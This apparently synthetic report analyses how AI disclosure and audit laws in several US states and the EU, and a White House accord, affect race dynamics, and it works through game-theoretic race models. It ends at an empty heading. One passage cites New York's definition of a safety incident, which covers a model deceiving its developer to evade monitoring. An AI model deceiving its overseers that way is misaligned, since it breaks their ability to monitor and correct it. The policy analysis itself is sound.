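# AI disclosure and audit rules and their effect on races between developers and between rival states

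## What AI accountability rules reveal, and how that could change a race

AI accountability rules are laws and voluntary commitments that apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They require these companies to report serious incidents, explain how they manage their models' dangers, and sometimes let outsiders check their claims. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The three state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union has its own rules, and in September 2026 six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

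Legislators wrote these laws to inform governments and the public, but competitors can also read whatever a company publishes. Disclosure may therefore affect race dynamics, meaning the pressure on competitors to move faster or less safely because each fears another will arrive first.

People disagree about whether transparency would ease a race or intensify it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that transparency gives companies a reason to "race to the top" on safety, since a company gains from good safeguards only if others can see them. Some supporters also argue that a developer that can see its rivals holding back can do the same without falling behind.

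In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a mathematical model of teams competing to build AI. In their model, the danger of disaster rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A leader that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead, and the competitor has a reason to do the same to catch up.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. MacKenzie has safeguards in mind, while the model concerns knowledge of who is ahead. Both could be right, so a rule's effect on a race depends largely on what it reveals and to whom.

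### Kinds of information and kinds of reader

Capability information shows how advanced a developer's systems are. Method information covers how the developer built them, and a rival could use it to copy them. Safety-practice information covers tests, safeguards, incidents and any rules the developer has for stopping work.

Safety disclosures can also reveal what a model is capable of. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A competitor reading such a report would learn about a failure of control, but also that the model is capable of the deception. Similarly, a risk assessment that finds a model can give expert-level help with a biological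 weapon is both a safety result and a measurement of scientific skill. Any rule that requires developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests will therefore reveal some of what their models can do.

Public disclosure is information that a developer must publish, where anyone can read it, including rivals and foreign states. Confidential reporting goes to a government body that does not publish it. An audit is a check by an independent party with access that the public lacks. Rivals normally learn what is in confidential reports and audit files only if the contents are leaked or later published. Rivals can also share information directly, for example at meetings where companies draft common standards.

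### Five channels from disclosure to competition

Developers can use information about capabilities to judge how close their rivals are. A leader that discovers a rival just behind it may hurry, while one that had feared a close rival but finds a wide gap can spend the extra time on safety. Secrecy does not remove the pressure to hurry, because developers then act on guesses, and fear of a close rival can cause as much haste as a true report of one. Public disclosure gives rivals this information most directly. Competitors could learn something new from a report on an unreleased model, but a report on one already on sale adds little to what they can find out by using it.

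To copy a leading model, a follower needs information about the methods used to build it. Learning how the leader trained its model saves the follower time and money, which narrows the gap and tightens the race. The profit the leader loses because disclosure helps its competitors is called a proprietary cost. Disclosure also has a weaker effect in the other direction, because a company that expects rivals to copy each advance gains less from rushing. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of a federal transparency bill, told Bloomberg Government that he does not want companies "giving away their secret sauce", by which he meant their algorithms and mathematics, but he does want some insight into how they train and test their models. It is technically hard to decide how much a company can reveal about training without giving away something useful, and Beyer's bill would leave that decision to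 regulators.

Hopes for a slower race depend on assurance that rivals are holding back. That assurance makes pacing possible, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows, as long as rivals do the same. Rivals need safety-practice information, especially the rules under which a developer would stop and whether it follows them, and must either see that information or trust someone who has. They also need verification, a way to check a rival's promise without relying on its word, and they need it quickly. If the monitoring lag, the time between a competitor's advance and its rivals learning of it, is many months, a developer that keeps its promise could fall far behind before it discovers that another has broken one.

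To confirm that a competitor has paused, a developer must learn something about that competitor's unreleased systems, and what it learns about their capabilities could alarm it. If it instead finds proof that the competitor is pressing ahead, it loses its reason for restraint.

Reputation pushes companies toward safety because customers can reward a careful company with contracts, and staff can reward it by staying. This requires public information about safeguards and incidents. Such information has an audience, since Bloomberg Government cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever. But reputation can also reward the wrong thing. A company that searches hard for problems and reports them honestly may look worse than one that barely searches, and a test result that alarms a safety researcher may convince a customer that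 the product is powerful.

Compliance costs money whatever a report contains and whether it is public or confidential, because staff still have to write it. If all competitors bear the cost equally, the whole field slows slightly, but if only some do, they lose ground to the rest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a December 2026 debate that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That objection has limited force against the frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A more serious concern is that the laws don't reach some competitors. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least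 partly in the state, so a foreign developer that stays out of New York bears none of the act's costs.

### What each rule requires

The rules differ less in what they demand than in where the information goes.

| Rule | What anyone can read | What goes to a government body, an auditor or the board | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | To the state: summaries of risk from internal use every three months; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
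| New York RAISE Act | The same two documents | To the state: the same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two documents; a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit report | To the auditor: unredacted material. To the state: the same summaries and 72-hour incident reports | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
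| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the content used in training | To the EU's AI Office: technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| White House Accord | No publication duty in press accounts of the text | To a committee of the company's board: findings of an internal team and an outside auditor | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |

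California set the pattern with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model covering its capabilities, limitations and safety results. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check. The aim is to produce evidence that can inform later policy. Slowing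 a race is not part of this rationale, so the law may be poorly suited to doing so.

New York's version is worded somewhat more strictly. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. During negotiations, lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's third-party audit requirement but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

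The framework is the most useful of these documents to a rival seeking assurance, because it has some legal force. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is 0.6 percent of the revenue that puts a company in the "large" category. The developer may also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so a competitor could be relying on outdated text for up to a month. More fundamentally, the ten required subjects do not include a rule for halting development. A developer can publish a complete and truthful framework without one, follow it faithfully, and still give rivals no reason to expect restraint.

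Keeping some material confidential weakens assurance further. New York requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Before then, the law requires them to send periodic summaries of the risks from a model's internal use to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must restrict access to authorized staff. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2028, the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated account of incidents each year. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, though they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

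A competitor that read everything New York makes public would learn how another company tests its models and what the tests found for models already on the market, but almost nothing about the systems the company runs internally. Keeping those systems private protects against alarm and copying, but it also denies rivals most of what they would need to confirm that the company had slowed down.

### The Illinois audit

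Illinois comes closest to verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making it the first state to require third-party audits, as the legal-news site Mondaq notes. The disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

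The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed the bill's first chamber, requires large developers to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy,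 as the law firm Wilson Sonsini also notes.

An outside auditor with real access will therefore be able to confirm or contradict a company's account of itself, and rivals will be able to read the auditor's conclusion without seeing the company's secrets, as assurance requires. But the auditor only checks whether the developer complies with the act, including its own framework, and does not judge whether it is moving too fast. Because audits are yearly, a breach just after one might also not surface for more than twelve months.

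### Europe and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act covers models trained with less computing power and requires developers to disclose more about their methods. Mondaq gives its threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source releases, must keep technical documentation that covers the training process and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, under confidentiality rules. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's routinely makes some information about method public, although a summary of data sources reveals far less than full instructions for training a model.

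The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the thinnest of these rules and the one that involves rivals most directly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the findings to an independent board committee.

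A competitor would learn little from a clean audit result under the accord. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's pass may not mean the same as another's. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Those meetings could in time make their audits comparable, and they give direct competitors a chance to talk about safety practice.

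### Federal bills at the end of 2026

Much of what the state laws make public was already public. New York's legislature acknowledged in the act that the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of rules up to June 2026, similarly finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Any effect on the race from new public information should therefore be small for companies that already disclosed a lot and larger for those that did not.

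The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill Beyer introduced with two colleagues in March 2026, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set public disclosure requirements for the largest models, including information about training. This would move American law toward disclosure of how models are made, where the main concern is that competitors could copy the methods.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would originally have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month.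 Under a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its audits and other states could copy them.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists frontier-model safety among the subjects they will probably take up. The law firm warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. The White House has already opposed a Utah disclosure bill from a Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia. It called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session.

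## One-shot race models: when knowing a rival's capability lowers safety

The claim that knowledge of rivals makes AI developers careless rests largely on mathematical models, because nobody can run the same race both with and without disclosure. Several later papers start from the one-shot model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team decides once how careful to be and then the race ends.

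Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is c − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner then uses its AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

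Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a team's performance by one unit, so μ expresses how much talent and money matter compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, a weak team gains little by being reckless. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

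### Why a visible rival makes the leader take risks

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities exactly. The follower can overtake only by accepting a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the leader's lead. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win by dropping to just under s − lead, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

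s − lead > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > lead/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above lead/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, the follower will undercut it. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, lead/e). With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4. A lead of e or more allows complete safety. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions unless their enmity is zero.

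The follower loses the race, but it still determines how much risk the leader takes. In equilibrium, the follower cuts its own safety until its performance almost matches the leader's, so the leader cannot be safer without losing.

### Comparing three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public-information case with a private-information case, in which each team knows only its own capability, and a no-information case, in which teams do not know even their own.

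With no information, two teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e). If that figure exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

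With private information, a team of capability c chooses safety of c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams expect to win and can be careful, so the danger comes from weak teams. Because the more capable team always wins, a disaster requires both teams to be weak.

The table gives the chance that a race ends in disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. The figures match the paper's description of how its plotted curves compare.

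| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A disclosure rule would move competitors from private information toward public information. That shift leaves the risk unchanged in the top row, nearly triples it in the second, and cuts it by a quarter in the third. The paper's main claim that knowledge raises the danger is therefore too broad. According to its own analysis, public information can be safer when both enmity and μ are low.

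In the second row, a team takes risks under private information only if its capability is below 2, and both teams fall below 2 in a quarter of races. Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the follower's capability is within 1 of its own, which happens in 44 percent of races. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks much faster than the chance that they are close in capability.

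In the third row, enmity is milder, and a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 or more chooses complete safety. A quarter of races have a gap that wide. Without seeing the gap, even the strongest possible team would choose safety of only 0.67, because a rival might be just behind. Low enmity alone does not guarantee this benefit. With e = 0.5, public information becomes the riskier condition once μ passes about 1.67.

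The no-information column is the safest throughout, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real state of AI research, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It has little bearing on policy, though, because no disclosure rule could remove a company's knowledge of what its own models can do. The more useful comparison is between private and public information, but wider research on contests does not settle that comparison either. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) cites a result by Wasser that, assuming equal average costs, competitors with no information put in less total effort than better-informed ones. Wasser found no general ranking between private and complete information.

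### Enmity and the number of competitors

Enmity raises the risk in all three conditions. It can come from an existing rivalry, or from a prize so valuable that losing it would be ruinous even if the competitors were friendly. The second source is easier to change, because competitors can agree in advance to share the winnings.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate part of any enormous future profit to good causes. If they all value those causes, the gap between winning and losing narrows and they act as if enmity had fallen. For example, if e = 1 and the teams pledge half the prize to causes that each values as highly as its own success, their effective enmity drops to 0.5. According to the table, with μ = 1 and public information, the risk then falls from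 67 to 42 percent. Such a pledge could offset the harm that disclosure does in some races, if rivals trust the winner to pay.

Extra competitors make close finishes more likely. Going from two teams to five, with μ = 4 and e = 1, raises the risk under public information from 23 to 45 percent. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always increases the danger under public information, but can reduce it under private information when μ is high, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk.

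### The jump at a tiny lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher performance is certain to win, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this rule as the main cause of the race to the bottom. If two evenly matched teams each have safety of 80 percent, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Either could raise its chance to 100 percent by cutting its safety to 79.9 percent. Almost any team would accept that trade, and its rival would then do the same.

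The trade-off changes if luck helps decide who wins. A team with a 50 percent chance of winning and safety of 80 percent has a 40 percent chance of a safe win. Suppose cutting safety to 76 percent raises its chance of winning only to 52 percent. Its chance of a safe win falls slightly, to 39.5 percent, so the cut isn't worth making even for a team that puts no value on its rival's success. If the same cut raised its chance of winning to 60 percent, the team would gain.

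The post derives a general rule from this. A small cut in safety benefits a team only if the proportional loss of safety is less than the proportional gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the share of expected value the team would lose if its rival won. That share is smaller when the rival is more careful, and if the rival is careful enough, the team does better to add safety. News about a competitor's safety practices could therefore encourage caution even where news about its capabilities does not. Armstrong and colleagues' comparison does not test this, because it varies only what teams know about capability.

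The jump also helps explain why teams in the model are safer when they don't know their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability cannot tell where the jump lies, so a small cut in safety brings only a small increase in its chance of winning. Uncertainty about rivals therefore has much the same effect as luck, and secrecy would improve safety less if real races already involve plenty of luck.

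### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuild the model with luck in it. They describe two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system, and keep the same trade-off between safety and performance. The difference is that better performance now only improves a state's odds:

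chance that A wins = exp(m × A's performance) / [exp(m × A's performance) + exp(m × B's performance)].

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness, or how much performance determines the winner. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win whatever the states do. As m approaches infinity, the better performer is certain to win and the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' version.

The effect is clearest when two rivals are level and know it. Armstrong and colleagues' teams would take no precautions in that case. With luck in the model, safety stays above zero, because the payoffs imply that each rival chooses a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity (e) of 0.9, this gives a safety level of 0.22 when m = 10 and 0.44 when m = 5, and both rivals choose complete safety once m falls below about 2.2.

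Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the follower has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear, but they cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the harm unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. As luck becomes more important, close rivals who know each other's capabilities soon raise their safety, because cutting corners no longer reliably wins the race. Safety recovers more slowly when capabilities are private, because a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks, which succeed more often as luck matters more.

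In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state whose performance is ahead by a tenth of the cost of complete safety has about a 65 percent chance of winning, by calculation from the paper's formula. The average capability gap between two states in this example is 0.48, and a performance lead of that size gives a 95 percent chance. Public information therefore becomes the riskier condition at about the point where the stronger of two typical rivals nearly always wins if both are equally careful.

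For the extreme case without luck, the paper states that public information is riskier if μ is greater than [(e + 1)³ + e²]/(3e). The cube appears to be a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a square instead when μ is at least 1 + e, so public information is riskier in more races than the printed condition implies. In the main example, μ is too low for the corrected condition to apply, and a direct calculation puts the risk at about 49.5 percent with or without public information. Public information therefore does harm in that example when decisiveness is above 6, but the harm almost disappears when there is no luck.

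Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, so where AI falls on this scale is a matter of judgment. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers must search among many ideas. By that reasoning, a race that developers can win by training larger versions of known systems would be more decisive than one that depends on an unexpected discovery. Legislators would have no established measure of decisiveness to consult when deciding what developers must publish, and it could rise while the law stayed the same.

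### Historical illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four Cold War cases. In two of them, the gap between the competitors was, or seemed, wide. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they could see how far behind they were and chose not to race.

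The other two cases are meant to show close competitors. The United States gave its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried to launch its own satellite, and did so four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race.

These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model because they were chosen to illustrate it. The evidence on missiles and satellites mostly concerns speed and quantity, not cuts to safety, and the paper acknowledges that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. The paper names no close competitor in the South African case, so the case provides little evidence about how close rivals behave when they cannot see each other's capabilities.

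They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast its remaining work accurately. It then spent heavily on the project and put less weight on safety. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered a world war by then and feared a German bomb. Enmity and decisiveness rose together, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

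In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities while still investing significantly in safety research. They take this as evidence against the earlier model's prediction. The evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody knows how much those laboratories would have spent on safety if they had kept their results secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

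### Other assumptions that affect the result

In both models, every competitor chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival's caution by being careful in return or punish a broken promise by speeding up. A team can therefore use what it knows about a rival only to judge how much risk it must take to win. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements, but their calculations leave out this effect. It may be large, since in a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

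Public information in these models is also always true. Khrushchev's boast was public but false, so it fits neither the private nor the public condition. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. A rule that only required competitors to report on themselves would not have achieved this, because the United States needed a reason to believe the reports. The models also leave out the possibility that a state chooses what to reveal or spies on its rival.

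Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the risk rises under all three information conditions. Each competitor bears the full burden of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies have powerful models in use at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state lowers its own safety when its rival cares less about disaster.

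Capabilities are fixed in both models, so a follower cannot catch up by reading what the leader publishes. The results therefore apply to information about developers' capabilities, but not to information about their methods.

The public condition also assumes far more disclosure than any AI law now in force requires. Every competitor knows exactly how capable the others currently are, including what they have not released. The state laws keep reports on internal use confidential, so a competitor would have only a rough and somewhat dated estimate of its rivals' capability. Armstrong and colleagues list such imprecise information as a refinement they did not attempt, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model it either.

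## Models of races over time: when seeing a rival's progress allows restraint

The one-shot models leave out how competitors respond after seeing each other's choices. Real developers train one AI system after another and can change speed when a competitor does. A company has less reason to speed up if it expects its rivals to respond.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin from this exchange and ask when rivals would stop without enforcement.

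### Stopping where a rival can see it

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. In the simplest version, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier also creates a hazard λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and both keep earning from what they have built.

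Suppose one firm has already stopped. The other gains profit at the rate α by continuing, but risks losing all its future profit at the rate λ, so it stops once λ reaches α. Now suppose both firms are still developing and λ has passed α. If one stops, the other sees this and immediately stops too, because it no longer has a reason to continue. The first firm can therefore end the danger while losing almost nothing to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with perfect observation, firms in equilibrium never develop the technology past the point where λ reaches α. The argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that those remaining will see it and face the same choice.

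The firms still go further than they would if they decided together. When both stop at once, each gives up its own growth but also escapes the damage from its rival's progress, so they would jointly stop when the hazard λ reaches α − β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that is a hazard of 0.25. The paper's formulas imply that competing firms continue until the hazard reaches 0.5, however well they can see each other's progress.

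### What slow news does

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. During the lag, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's continued racing still risks disaster. If the average lag is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain to come eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop also remain, so a long lag does not make disaster inevitable.

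When the hazard is constant and above α, a firm gains by stopping first only if news arrives at a rate above

r × α / (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. The paper's example has r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which puts the limit at 1/15, or an average lag of 15 time units. Disaster takes only one time unit on average if the race continues. At the limit, the news therefore has about a 6 percent chance of arriving before the disaster does. A firm would still take that gamble, because a safe joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much to it as racing forever.

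Such limited monitoring is enough here because stopping removes all the danger and does not reduce current profit. If powerful AI models remained dangerous after development stopped, a joint stop would be worth less, and firms would need faster news of rivals' progress before risking one.

Faster news also gives each firm a reason to prefer stopping second, since the second firm gains a little extra technology before it responds. That advantage shrinks as the lag gets shorter, but the danger of waiting does not, so neither firm waits long. Once news is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and firms overshoot the perfect-observation limit by an expected amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag.

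### Trust that a rival will respond

So far each firm has known that its rival responds to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy" and the type that responds to incentives rational. A crazy type could be a developer that does not believe in the danger.

Two rational firms that are unsure of each other can restrain themselves in two ways. One may stop first and hope the other follows, which becomes more attractive as news of a rival's actions travels faster. Or both may stop at a moment they both expect, without waiting for proof. Faster news makes this second arrangement harder to sustain, because a firm loses little by continuing to develop until it sees that its rival has stopped.

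In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 time units on average, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in ruin, because firms would rather wait for proof than stop on trust, but news is too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. Below 0.56 units, stopping first is worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Even instant news would not help if each firm thought the chance of a rational rival was below about 5 percent.

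These percentages are low because the example makes a joint stop so valuable, and they don't show how much trust real developers need. The more important result is that a modest improvement in monitoring can make restraint harder even when a large improvement would make it easier. A disclosure rule that gave rivals slightly faster news of each other would therefore not necessarily help.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

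*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later, drops the assumption that stopping is final. Each firm can choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If the more advanced firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with that firm. Pacing in this model means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

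Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down as well, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, because the rival erodes its profit more slowly. Mutual pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and spares it the hazard. These quantities divide races into three regimes:

| Hazard of racing | Equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting mutual pacing is impossible | Below 0.5 |
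| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times is not an equilibrium | Above 1.0 |

If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, the model uses an "effective" hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising one does.

In the lowest regime, a firm does better by racing than it would if both firms paced, and it can guarantee itself that payoff whatever its rival does. In the highest regime, a firm with a lead gains by slowing to the threshold for a while, even if its rival keeps racing, because the leader alone determines the danger.

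In the middle regime, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the firm per unit of current profit. If it gives up its lead by slowing until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing. It gets 0.370, calculated from the paper's formulas, if the rival paces alongside it instead.

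Firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever after either one departs from it. The threat is credible in the middle regime because racing is also an equilibrium there. Firms give up less by pacing when safety advances faster. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed in the example above, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2.

Pacing also requires safety to be close behind the firms' models. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of r = 3, two tied firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.085 time units (calculated from the paper's formulas). Developers whose models were already well ahead of safety could see each other's progress perfectly and still not slow down.

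The hazard in these comparisons includes only the firms' own lost profits. Firms that cared about harm to other people would pace more readily. Both papers also assume that everyone knows how large the hazard is, but developers disagree about this, and incident reports might persuade one of them that the hazard is larger than it had believed. Such evidence could move a race from one regime to another without revealing anything about who is ahead, but neither paper examines this.

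### How long a rival's progress can stay hidden

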